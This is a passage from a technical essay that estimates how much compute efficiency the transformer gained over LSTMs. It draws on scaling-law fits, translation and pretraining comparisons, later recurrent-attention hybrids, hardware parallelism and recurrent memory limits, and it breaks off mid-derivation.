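(39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

When the gain changes with scale, the measured gain depends on whether C is the LSTM's compute budget or the transformer's. We can start from an LSTM trained with C and calculate how much less compute a transformer needs to match it, or start from a transformer trained with C and calculate how much more an LSTM needs. The second calculation gives a larger answer because it compares the designs at a lower loss, where the gap is wider.

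| Budget (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the transformer has this budget |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁹ | 49 | 223 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 365 | 3,600 |

The last row uses the budget that Gundlach and colleagues chose to represent 2023. They estimated a factor of 352 for the move from LSTMs to transformers at that scale. Its closeness to 365 is a coincidence, because the two figures compare different things.

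Gundlach and colleagues' 352-fold gain is for a historical transformer that divides compute between parameters and data as Kaplan and colleagues recommended. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that large models did better with fewer parameters and more data. Gundlach and colleagues counted this correction as a separate gain of 3.7, which brings the combined gain to 1,309. If the transformer has the 2023 budget, the fit for the historical transformer gives a gain of about 1,400 with compute divided optimally. Dividing by 3.7 gives about 380, so the fits reproduce the published 352 to within about 8%.

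The fits also give 6.8 and 24.6 at the two losses, somewhat below the reported 7.9 and 29. Rounding can explain the difference, since an LSTM exponent of 0.0667, which rounds to 0.067, gives 8.0 and 29.6. Calculating the first figure from individual training runs instead of the fitted curves gives 5.9.

The gain of 29 already depends on some extrapolation. The largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, and the fit predicts a loss of about 4.8 at that scale. An LSTM would need roughly eight times as much compute to reach a loss of 4.4.

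The paper estimates a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute budgets. The fit for the historical transformer gives this gain when the transformer uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, slightly less than the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP that Vaswani and colleagues estimated for their base model.

### Accounting for progress up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain Ho and colleagues' finding that better methods had produced a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they multiplied the gain of 7.9 by estimates from other research for three further improvements: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The product was about 76, which is 290 times too small.

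At the 2023 budget, the gap is much smaller:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---:|
| LSTM to historical transformer | 352 |
| Better division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Improvements with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 3,360 |

The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of this total on a logarithmic scale. If the calculation is right, progress in training methods was much less steady than a constant yearly rate suggests, because most of it came from one design change whose benefit grew with compute.

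The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the figure from Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the difference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the total also leaves out the methods that made long contexts practical. An experiment with sequences of 128 tokens can't measure their effect.

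Coming close to 22,000 is weak support for the extrapolation, because the true figure could be far lower if Whitfill's objection to the statistical model is right. There would then be much less to attribute to the transformer. The paper's extrapolated total has also changed. Its abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gave 6,930, about twice the latest figure.

### Comparison with the translation results

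*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also classifies the transformer as an improvement that depends on scale, and estimates its gain at 20 to 50. This range overlaps with the calculation above, but it isn't independent evidence from LSTMs. Sanderson and colleagues tested other improvements themselves but took the transformer's gain from the 2017 translation results. For the lower end, they divided 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the base transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸, which gives 23. They attribute the larger number to the best earlier French system, but in the original results it is the training compute for the German version of the ConvS2S ensemble. The upper end compares the big transformer with the French version of the same ensemble, so both ends are comparisons with a group of convolutional networks.

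The translation results suggest that a good part of the estimated gap of 77 for 2017 could be the value of attention, which recurrent systems already had by then. Hernandez and Brown found that the Transformer needed about 61 times less compute than a 2014 LSTM translator without soft attention, but only about nine times less than GNMT, which had it. The LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues trained had no attention, and their estimate of 77 is much closer to 61 than to 9. However, translation and language modelling are different tasks, and the 2014 translator lacked other improvements as well.

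### How representative was the LSTM?

The LSTMs had no attention, so the experiment measures the combined effect of adding attention and removing recurrence. This is the most important limitation for anyone who wants to know what the 2017 publication added. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to fit a third curve, for LSTMs with soft attention.

The slope for these small LSTMs may also differ from the slope for large ones, because the split of parameters within an LSTM changes with size. In the largest LSTM, the vocabulary table holds about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, and the recurrent layer, which processes the sequence, holds only 1.2 million. The model also uses the table to score every possible next token, which takes most of its compute. The largest transformer, by comparison, has about 16 million parameters outside its table. As an LSTM gets wider, its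 recurrent layer grows with the square of the width while the table grows only in proportion to the width, so the recurrent layer's share of the parameters rises.

Gundlach and colleagues checked whether one layer was a fair choice and found that two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size they tested and had a smaller exponent. But this may be true only of narrow models. In the speech experiments, Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs worked best with about one layer for every 256 units of width. A single layer is reasonable at widths up to 384, but the extrapolated curve, taken literally, describes a one-layer LSTM with a budget of 10²² FLOP, which nobody would build.

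The short sequences probably make the gap look smaller than it would be in practice. In Kaplan's comparison, LSTMs fell behind late in a 1,024-token context, and 128-token sequences leave out most of that range. However, the LSTM was also handicapped in training, because backpropagation went back through only 32 tokens at a time to save memory. The LSTM therefore got no direct training signal for longer connections, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens.

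Counting operations also favours the LSTM, because it leaves out the time lost when parallel hardware is partly idle.

More tuning could change the result in either direction, but it would probably help the LSTM more. Gundlach and colleagues gave all the designs similar learning-rate searches and also tested dropout on the LSTM. At a width of 64, the LSTM's best loss was higher with dropout (6.5) than without it (5.9). The researchers acknowledged that a more extensive search at every size might improve the LSTM's exponent. They also found very little earlier research on scaling LSTMs, whereas people had spent years working out how to scale transformers. Christiano raised this problem in 2021, when he discussed comparing a method that people have adapted to large scale with one that they haven't.

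The exponent of 0.067 therefore describes a particular kind of LSTM trained in a particular way, not recurrent networks in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reached a lower loss than transformers for the same compute.

### How uncertain is the extrapolation?

The 2023 budget is roughly 100,000 times larger than the budgets in the experiment. The LSTM curve has to extend even further, because an LSTM would need about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a transformer with a gain of 352. That is tens of millions of times the compute used for the largest LSTM Gundlach and colleagues trained.

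Over such a distance, a small error in the exponent has a large effect. They tested this by making the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% larger or smaller, which changes it by less than 0.007. The effect depends on which point of the curve stays fixed:

| Point held fixed | Lowest total gain in 2023 | Highest total gain in 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 485 | 35,860 |
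| The coefficient A | 17 | 2.16 million |

The first row is the more useful test because it fixes the curve at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which keeps the loss measured there and changes only the slope beyond it. Holding the coefficient fixed instead fixes the curve at 1 FLOP, far below any real model, so changing the exponent also changes the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the experiment has already measured it.

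Even this more careful test gives a range whose upper end is 74 times its lower end. If the other gains stay the same, the factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers could be anywhere from about 50 to about 3,800. The lower end is well above Christiano's threshold of four, so his first impression that the effect was too small looks wrong for large models, if they are compared with LSTMs without attention.

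The 95% interval for the LSTM's exponent is only ±0.001, but this can understate the uncertainty because it describes how well a straight line fits the points and doesn't cover poor tuning or a change of slope at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues also repeated the fits with irreducible losses from 1.6 to 2.2, and found that this affected the total much less than changing the exponents did.

The evidence is much stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. The transformer had a steeper curve in both the speech and text experiments, but a hundredfold increase in the LSTM's budget multiplies the transformer's gain by 2 in speech and by 3.6 in text. None of the experiments described here used LSTMs trained with anywhere near the compute budgets of 2023, so the figure of 352 is a projection from small models.

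### Why the choice of baseline changes the rate of progress

A gain that grows with compute can pass for steady progress in methods, and the fits show how large this effect could be. Suppose that developers adopt the modern transformer, invent nothing else and increase their budgets 3.5-fold a year. We can compare each model they train with an LSTM and with the modern transformer design itself:

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the modern transformer design |
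|---|---:|---:|
| 10¹⁸ | 91 | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 544 | 1 |
| 10²² | 3,250 | 1 |

The first and last rows are a little over seven years apart, and nobody has a new idea in that time. Training methods still appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM. Both columns are correct, but only the one measured against the modern transformer reflects the lack of new ideas, because it shows no improvement.

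Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The gain from these models over LSTMs also grows by about 63% a year as budgets rise, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2. That constant figure is disputed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, cites experiments in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models was well above 2 and kept growing with compute. If those results are right, measured progress against ordinary transformers would also grow as budgets rise, though still much more slowly than against LSTMs.

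Another way to remove the effect of rising budgets is to hold compute fixed. Forethought did this with figures from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. With the budgets that developers actually used, the efficiency of training methods improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold improvement still came from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

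The right baseline depends on the question. Someone forecasting next year's training methods should compare them with the best current design, because the lead over LSTMs can grow without any new ideas. An LSTM baseline is appropriate for measuring how much better transformers had become than the LSTMs of 2017. But it measures the transformer's counterfactual contribution only if LSTMs would otherwise have stayed the same, and many researchers were still trying to improve them in 2017.

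## Testing the alternative: LSTMs with soft attention, 2016 to 2019

The LSTMs in the scaling experiments had no attention, so they were weaker than the realistic alternative to the transformer, an LSTM with soft attention such as Google's GNMT. In 2018 and 2019, several teams tested improved LSTMs against transformers. The results were much closer than the scaling experiments suggest, but all the models were small by later standards.

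### An LSTM translator with newer training techniques

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) examined how much of the transformer's lead in translation came from its design and how much from the training techniques that came with it. They worked at Google, and two of them, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, had helped invent the transformer, so they are unlikely to have put it at a disadvantage by mistake.

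Chen and colleagues started from GNMT and called the improved system RNMT+. Its encoder has six LSTM layers that all process the sentence in both directions, while GNMT had one such layer and seven that worked in one direction. RNMT+ has no self-attention, but its soft attention between encoder and decoder has four heads instead of one. They also added normalization inside each LSTM cell, label smoothing, and a learning rate that rises early in training and falls later. GNMT's processors had updated the shared parameters independently, but Chen and colleagues switched to synchronous training, in which all processors finish their share of a batch before the parameters change.

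| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GNMT | 24.67 | 38.95 | – |
| ConvS2S | 25.01 | 39.49 | 263 |
| Transformer (base) | 27.26 | 39.43 | 93 |
| Transformer (big) | 27.94 | 40.73 | 375 |
| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 41.00 | 379 |

RNMT+ beat the big transformer by 0.55 BLEU in German and 0.27 in French. The French lead is small enough to treat as a tie, because the reported error margins cover only fluctuations late in a single training run. The transformer's scores here are lower than the 28.4 and 41.8 that Vaswani and colleagues reported, mainly because Chen and colleagues scored more strictly. They averaged the scores of 21 consecutive evaluations, did not average saved parameters, and left out text clean-up that would have added about 0.6 BLEU. Comparing RNMT+'s 41.00 in French with the original 41.8 would therefore put RNMT+ at an unfair disadvantage.

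The two systems also needed similar amounts of compute. Processing a pair of 50-token sentences once takes 28.1 billion operations in RNMT+ and 31.2 billion in the big transformer. Over all passes through the data, RNMT+ used about 8% fewer operations than the transformer for French and 18% fewer for German. The original results implied that the transformer needed only one-ninth to one-fifth as much compute as earlier LSTM systems, but it had no such advantage over RNMT+, an LSTM with up-to-date training.

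The transformer still needed less processor time. Each graphics processor handled 50 sentence pairs a second with the big transformer and 30 with the LSTM-based RNMT+, and it carried out about 54% as many operations per second with RNMT+. Chen and colleagues compensated by using 32 processors for RNMT+ and 16 for the transformer. RNMT+ took twice as many processor-hours as the transformer for French and 1.7 times as many for German.

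To measure what each technique contributed, they removed one at a time and retrained both systems on French:

| Technique removed | BLEU lost by RNMT+ | BLEU lost by the big transformer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Label smoothing | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Multiple attention heads | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Synchronous training | 1.32 | Training failed |
| Normalization | Training failed | Training failed |

The three measured losses for RNMT+ add up to 2.55 BLEU, more than its 2.05 lead over GNMT, so the techniques must partly depend on each other. Label smoothing, normalization and synchronous training come from papers of 2015 and 2016, and only the multiple heads come from "Attention Is All You Need". A team that had never heard of the transformer could therefore have built most of RNMT+, but might have taken longer, because RNMT+ appeared ten months after the transformer and Chen and colleagues took the idea of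 normalizing the LSTM from the transformer.

Domhan (2018), in *How Much Attention Do You Need?*, similarly found that recurrent and convolutional translation models performed almost as well as the transformer when they used other parts of its design but not self-attention.

### Mixing the two designs

Chen and colleagues also combined the encoder of one system with the decoder of the other. These are the French scores:

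| | Transformer decoder | RNMT+ decoder |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transformer encoder | 40.73 | 41.12 |
| RNMT+ encoder | 39.92 | 41.00 |

Chen et al. concluded that the transformer is the better encoder and the LSTM the better decoder. Their evidence on the decoder is stronger. Switching to the LSTM decoder added 0.39 BLEU with one encoder and 1.08 with the other. Switching to the transformer encoder added 0.81 with a transformer decoder but only 0.12 with an LSTM decoder, which is within the error margin. Domhan also found that self-attention mattered much more in the encoder, and that a recurrent or convolutional network could usually replace it in the decoder without loss of quality.

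The success of LSTM decoders in translation is relevant to language modelling, because models like GPT also predict the next token. But a translation decoder generates one sentence at a time and can draw on the source through soft attention, so its success doesn't show that an LSTM could keep track of a long document.

The best scores came from larger hybrids. Stacking four transformer layers on a trained RNMT+ encoder gave 41.67 BLEU in French and 28.62 in German, and running two encoders side by side gave 41.66 and 28.84. Part of this gain may come from the extra layers. Bansal and colleagues chose to study another hybrid, a transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder, because it was widely used in industry, and they cite Google and Microsoft as examples.

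### LSTM pretraining before BERT

Much of the success of later language models comes from pretraining, in which a network first learns to predict ordinary text and then applies what it learned to other tasks. BERT, a transformer that Google released in October 2018, made the method standard, but it had already worked with LSTMs.

Peters, Neumann and colleagues introduced the best-known example, ELMo, in *Deep contextualized word representations* (February 2018). They trained a two-layer LSTM to predict the next and previous words in about 30 million sentences from the Billion Word benchmark. They then fixed its parameters and fed its internal vectors into existing systems for six language tasks. Adding ELMo cut these systems' errors by 6–25% and set a record on all six tasks. In question answering, it raised the score from 81.1 to 85.8.

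Later in 2018, the same group tested whether the LSTM was essential by repeating the pretraining with a deeper LSTM and a six-layer transformer (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*). The first row of the table is for older word vectors that ignore context. The last four columns give scores for judging whether one sentence follows from another, identifying who did what to whom, analysing grammar and finding names.

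| Network | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity | Inference | Roles | Grammar | Names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 77.0 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| LSTM, two layers | 76 | 39.7 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| LSTM, four layers | 151 | 37.5 | 80.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| Transformer | 38 | 40.7 | 79.4 | 84.1 | 93.7 | 91.1 |

Both LSTMs beat the transformer on every task, but by at most 0.7 points. Pretraining with any of these networks added at least 1.2 points. The transformer had half as many parameters as the smaller LSTM, and its layers ran three to five times faster, although the LSTM's code was less well optimized.

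### The LSTM in the first GPT paper

The first GPT paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), found a much larger gap in the transformer's favour. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained a 12-layer transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it by continuing to train all its parameters on each new task. When they replaced the transformer with an LSTM in the same procedure, the average score on eight tasks fell 5.6 points, from 74.7 to 69.1.

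The drop was uneven across tasks. The LSTM lost 15.1 points on judging whether sentences are grammatical and 10.2 on rating how similar two sentences are, together more than half of the total drop. It lost only 0.8 points on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and it did slightly better than the transformer on one paraphrase task.

This LSTM was a weak baseline, with a single layer of 2,048 units and no attention. A layer of that width has roughly 23 to 34 million parameters, depending on the size of its input, while the transformer's 12 layers have about 85 million. Radford and colleagues did not report the LSTM's loss or training compute, so the experiment can't be used to calculate a compute-equivalent gain, and it is even weaker evidence about LSTMs with soft attention.

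In the same experiment, the transformer averaged only 59.9 without pretraining, 9.2 points below the pretrained LSTM. When OpenAI announced the first GPT, it credited earlier research that had pretrained LSTMs and fine-tuned them to classify documents. Pretraining, the most valuable part of GPT's method, was therefore available without the transformer.

The ELMo and GPT comparisons disagree partly because they used different texts. Billion Word consists of separate sentences, so models trained on it have no long context to use, while Radford and colleagues chose books for their long continuous passages. Their transformer was also larger than their LSTM, whereas the LSTMs were larger in the ELMo comparison.

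A transformer with lower perplexity than a recurrent model can still be worse at some tasks. *Why Self-Attention?* (2018) describes an experiment in which a recurrent language model had higher perplexity than a transformer but was better at making verbs agree with their subjects, especially when verb and subject were far apart.

### One attention head on one graphics processor

*Single Headed Attention RNN* (Merity, 2019) tested an LSTM language model with self-attention, which is closer to the real alternative. The model has four LSTM layers of 1,024 units, each followed by a feed-forward network. In the main version, one layer also has a single attention head that can attend to up to 5,000 earlier positions.

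Merity trained it on enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a Wikipedia archive. Researchers score models on this benchmark in bits per character, the loss per character computed with a base-2 logarithm. Lower scores are better, and one bit equals 0.69 nats.

| Model | Attention heads | Parameters (millions) | Bits per character |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Merity's LSTM without attention | 0 | 51 | 1.330 |
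| Earlier LSTM, carefully tuned | 0 | 48 | 1.195 |
| Mogrifier LSTM, a modified design | 0 | 48 | 1.146 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 24 | 44 | 1.11 |
| Merity's LSTM with one head | 1 | 52 | 1.076 |
| Merity's LSTM with a head in every layer | 4 | 54 | 1.068 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 160 | 41 | 1.06 |
| Adaptive Transformer | 96 | 39 | 1.02 |
| Sparse Transformer | 240 | 95 | 0.99 |

The LSTM with one attention head beat an early transformer and came close to the smaller Transformer-XL. It trained in about 12.5 hours on one graphics processor, with very little tuning. The best transformer of similar size was clearly ahead, at 1.02.

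Adding one attention head improves on the best LSTM without attention in the table by 0.07 bits. The improvement over the version Merity ran without attention is 0.25 bits, but this exaggerates the value of attention because that version used settings chosen for the version with four heads.

Merity presented the model as alternate history, set in a world where Vaswani and colleagues never published their paper. He thought researchers in that world would probably have made progress in another direction instead of stalling until somebody reinvented multi-head attention. He also argued that a successful method attracts engineering effort, which makes it even stronger. In 2019, no fast, widely supported LSTM code had built-in normalization, so anyone who wanted to try it had to write their own, which was usually slower.

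This supports Christiano's view that the lack of large recurrent models after 2017 partly reflects where people put their effort. Merity, working alone with one processor, got close to what well-funded teams had achieved a year or so earlier. But he knew about the transformer and adapted its feed-forward layer and its method of scoring attention. The idea of letting an LSTM attend to its own earlier outputs is older than the transformer, and Merity had worked on it in 2016.

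### What attention, recurrence and training each contributed

A later experiment separates attention from recurrence more cleanly. *When Attention Meets Fast Recurrence* (Lei, 2021) used a simplified recurrent unit from 2018 whose large matrix multiplications don't depend on the previous step. A computer can do them for all positions at once, so only entry-by-entry operations, which take little compute, have to run in order. Lei added self-attention to this unit and trained a ten-layer network on enwik8 with the same settings as the 12-layer Transformer-XL.

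The network scored 1.03 against 1.06 for Transformer-XL, which had almost the same number of parameters, and it reached Transformer-XL's level in about a fifth of the processor time. When Lei varied the amount of attention, the network scored 1.190 with none, 1.033 with attention in one layer and 1.022 with attention in all ten. A single attention layer therefore gave 93% of the improvement that all ten gave. Attention worked much less well in the first layer than in higher ones.

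The next table sets these results beside the earlier ones.

| Change | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better training, more attention heads and a new encoder | GNMT to RNMT+ | 24.67 to 28.49 BLEU (German), 38.95 to 41.00 (French) |
| Adding self-attention to a recurrent network | Lei's network with none and with one layer | 1.190 to 1.033 bits |
| Replacing recurrence with self-attention | RNMT+ to the big transformer | 28.49 to 27.94 BLEU (German), 41.00 to 40.73 (French), with 40–50% less processor time |
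| Replacing recurrence with more self-attention | Merity's LSTM with four heads to Transformer-XL | 1.068 to 1.06 bits |

At this scale, most of the improvement in quality came from attention and better training. Removing recurrence mainly saved processor time, and Lei's results suggest that a better recurrent unit could have saved much of that time too.

### Equal results in 2018 and a thousand times more compute

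RNMT+ used on the order of 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues chose to represent 2023, so a difference in scaling exponents could still produce a large gap at the larger scale.

Suppose an LSTM with attention and a transformer are equally efficient at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the transformer then gets a thousand times more compute. If the transformer's scaling exponent is 0.093, as Gundlach and colleagues measured, and the LSTM's is a, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM becomes 1,000^(0.093/a − 1).

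| Exponent of the LSTM with attention | Gain at 10²² FLOP |
|---:|---:|
| 0.093 | 1 |
| 0.090 | 1.3 |
| 0.080 | 3.1 |
| 0.067 | 14.6 |

The last row uses the exponent of an LSTM without attention. The comparisons from 2018 and 2019 can't show which row is right, because each tested a design at only one or two sizes. Even testing across a tenfold range of compute would hardly be enough. Over that range, exponents of 0.093 and 0.080 give reducible losses only 3% apart, and Bansal and colleagues found that chance differences between training runs can change the loss by up to 2%.

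There are also two reasons to expect the LSTM to fall behind. Translation involves single sentences, while later language models use contexts of thousands of tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues found LSTMs weakest on long contexts. RNMT+ made up for slow processing by spreading each batch over more processors, but this stops helping once larger batches no longer speed up learning.

In Bansal and colleagues' translation experiments, a transformer and a hybrid with an LSTM decoder shared a data exponent, but the fitted curves imply that with unlimited data the transformer would reach a loss of 0.87 and the hybrid 0.97. The LSTM decoder apparently made less use of its parameters, a weakness that small datasets partly hid. The experiments may exaggerate this weakness, because the researchers had optimized the training settings for a transformer.

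### The missing scaling experiment

A brief literature search found no published curve of loss against training compute for LSTMs with self-attention. The nearest results vary the amount of data instead of compute. Hestness and colleagues measured a data exponent of about 0.128 for an LSTM translator with soft attention, but did not train a transformer alongside it. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) tested how well data-scaling curves for Bansal's hybrid extrapolate from 256 million to 512 million sentence pairs. The typical error in log perplexity over that single doubling ranged from 0.012 to 0.19, depending on the formula. Newer recurrent and hybrid models have reached much larger scales, but most replace the LSTM with another kind of recurrence.

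An experiment to fill the gap would train four kinds of language model on the same text with the same tokenizer:

- an LSTM without attention, to connect with existing results
- an LSTM with one self-attention layer, like Merity's
- an LSTM with self-attention, feed-forward networks, residual connections and normalization in every layer
- a decoder-only transformer in the 2017 style.

Comparing the last two would show the effect of removing recurrence. One set of runs should use only techniques published before June 2017, to estimate what the field could have achieved without the transformer. A second set could use everything known today, to find out whether LSTMs have a limit that newer techniques don't remove.

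The compute budgets should run from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP in tenfold steps, with at least four model sizes at each. The researchers would fit curves to the results from the four smaller budgets and use them to predict the results at the largest. They could use *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) as a template. It compares transformers with a newer recurrent design at four sizes from 100 million to 3 billion parameters and five budgets from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and saves compute by reusing checkpoints from the longest runs for the smaller budgets. A run of 10²¹ FLOP would take about 700 hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Sixteen such runs would take about 11,000 chip-hours, and more in practice because LSTMs use chips less efficiently.

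Each design needs its own balance between model size and training data. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* reports that, for the same compute, the best redesigned LSTMs were larger than the best transformers. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) reports that other efficient designs did best when they were smaller than transformers and trained on more data. It also finds that batch size and learning rate visibly shift the compute-optimal frontier.

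Every design should therefore get the same number of tuning runs, perhaps 50 at each of three sizes, varying learning rate, batch size, dropout and depth. If an LSTM's best loss is still falling after the fiftieth run, the LSTM can probably do better than its curve shows. The researchers should also repeat some runs, because Bansal and colleagues estimated that a 2% random variation in loss gives their data exponent a standard deviation of 0.02.

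The experiment should use contexts of 128, 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, with backpropagation through the whole context. Measuring the loss at each position would show whether attention corrects the LSTM's weakness late in a text. The experiment should report both operations and processor-hours, because a design can match the transformer in operations and still take too many processor-hours to train.

| Result for LSTMs with attention | Implication |
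|---|---|
| Same exponent as the transformer and similar loss | Removing recurrence mainly saved processor time, and LSTMs could have continued the trend at a higher cost |
| Same exponent but higher loss | The transformer's advantage was a fixed multiple of compute, worth a fixed number of years at a steady rate of progress |
| Exponent between those of the plain LSTM and the transformer | Attention explains part of the transformer's growing advantage, and removing recurrence explains the rest |
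| Exponent no better than the plain LSTM's | Removing recurrence accounts for the growing advantage, and improving LSTMs would have been a poor substitute |
| Loss stops improving at some size despite careful tuning | LSTMs had a real ceiling, as Branwen and Yudkowsky suspected |

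## Checking whether recurrent models can be trained at large scale

Nobody has published that experiment, but researchers have since trained recurrent models with billions of parameters. We can therefore ask whether the barrier to scaling recurrence was fundamental or a matter of engineering. LSTMs trained slowly because each step needs the result of the one before, and their fixed-size memory made it hard to recall details from a long text. Later work has largely solved the slow training, but the limited memory is a more basic constraint. The most successful designs get around it by adding a few attention layers.

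### Why equal compute can mean unequal training time

Training a six-layer LSTM on a text of 1,000 tokens takes 2,010 consecutive stages, 1,005 for the forward pass and 1,005 for backpropagation. This count already allows the layers to overlap, since the second layer can start on the first token as soon as the first layer has finished with it. A six-layer transformer needs about 24 stages for both passes, because each layer has an attention stage and a feed-forward stage, and the number is the same for a text of 10,000 tokens.

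To see how this affects training time, suppose each network needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP to process a batch of texts, on a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The arithmetic takes 20 milliseconds for either network. Suppose each stage also has a fixed delay of 20 microseconds while the chip starts the operation and fetches data. These delays add half a millisecond to the transformer's time and 40 milliseconds to the LSTM's. The table shows the results for other invented settings.

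| Setting | LSTM (ms) | Transformer (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Texts of 1,000 tokens | 60 | 20.5 | 2.9 |
| 16 times as many texts in the batch | 360 | 320.5 | 1.1 |
| The original number of tokens, in texts of 10,000 | 420 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Texts of 1,000 tokens, with a delay of 2 microseconds | 24 | 20.0 | 1.2 |

A larger batch hides most of the delay, but longer texts make the delay much worse, and language models moved towards longer texts after 2017. The third row leaves out the extra arithmetic that self-attention needs for long texts. Including it would narrow the gap somewhat.

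Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, explain one source of the delay. A graphics processor divides a large matrix multiplication among many small processing units. In a recurrent layer such as an LSTM, each unit needs results from the others before it can process the next token, so the chip has to write those results to its main memory and read them back at every token.

### Was the transformer lucky with its hardware?

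*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms had existed for decades, but ordinary processors were slow at multiplying large matrices. Neural networks became successful only after researchers repurposed graphics chips developed for video games and animation.

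The same argument could apply to LSTMs. Graphics chips are best at large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a transformer. In the last row of the table, a chip with a much shorter delay nearly removes the LSTM's disadvantage on texts of 1,000 tokens. But building one would have been risky. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop.

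One reply is that a good design should suit the hardware. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that an architecture should be able to represent as many kinds of problem as possible while remaining parallel enough to train on huge amounts of text. By this standard, the LSTM's slow training is a flaw in its design, because better chips could shorten each step but the steps would still have to run in order.

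Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. We may not need to know that to estimate what would have happened after 2017, because researchers without the transformer would have had the same graphics chips for years and would have needed another design that suited those chips. Merrill and colleagues argue that such designs exist, and that some can represent more problems than transformers while being about as parallel in practice. Hardware is therefore a better explanation for why LSTMs fell behind than for why the transformer in particular replaced them.

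### The limits of a fixed-size memory

A transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A recurrent layer has a fixed amount of memory, which must hold everything needed later. Merrill and colleagues compared how much different layers store in a model with seven billion parameters after about 32,000 tokens. The last row adds an ordinary LSTM layer with 4,096 units, counting both its memory and its output.

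| Type of layer | Numbers stored |
|---|---:|
| Full attention | 268 million |
| Attention to the latest 4,096 tokens, with shared keys and values | 8.4 million |
| Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent layer | 550,000 |
| LSTM with 4,096 units | 8,192 |

Mishra and colleagues argue that this small memory, rather than the nonlinear update, is the main reason LSTMs do worse at language modelling than newer recurrent networks. Widening an LSTM is a poor remedy because the number of recurrent weights grows with the square of its width. To store as much as the Gated DeltaNet layer, an LSTM layer would need about 276,000 units and 300 billion recurrent weights.

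Newer recurrent layers get a larger memory by storing a matrix instead of a vector. Like self-attention, they compute a query, a key and a value for each token. To store a token, the layer multiplies its value v by its key k and adds the resulting matrix, vkᵀ, to the memory S. To look something up, it multiplies S by a query. If the query equals k, and k has length 1, the result is v plus traces of any other values whose keys overlap with k. With 96 entries per key, as in the table, at most 96 keys can avoid overlapping with each other, so a longer list of items must have some overlapping keys.

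Gated DeltaNet reduces the overlap by erasing what it previously stored under a key before adding the new value:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, αₜ sets how much of the old memory stays, and βₜ sets how strongly the layer erases the old entry. Managing the memory better postpones the problem, but a long enough list of facts will still exceed any memory of fixed size.

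### Computing a recurrence in parallel

The Gated DeltaNet formula also makes parallel training possible, because αₜ, βₜ and the vectors don't depend on the previous memory. A simpler recurrence with a single number as its memory shows how this works:

mₜ = fₜmₜ₋₁ + uₜ

If fₜ and uₜ depend only on the input, the computer can calculate them for all positions at once. It can also merge two steps into one before knowing the memory at the start:

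m₂ = f₂f₁m₀ + (f₂u₁ + u₂)

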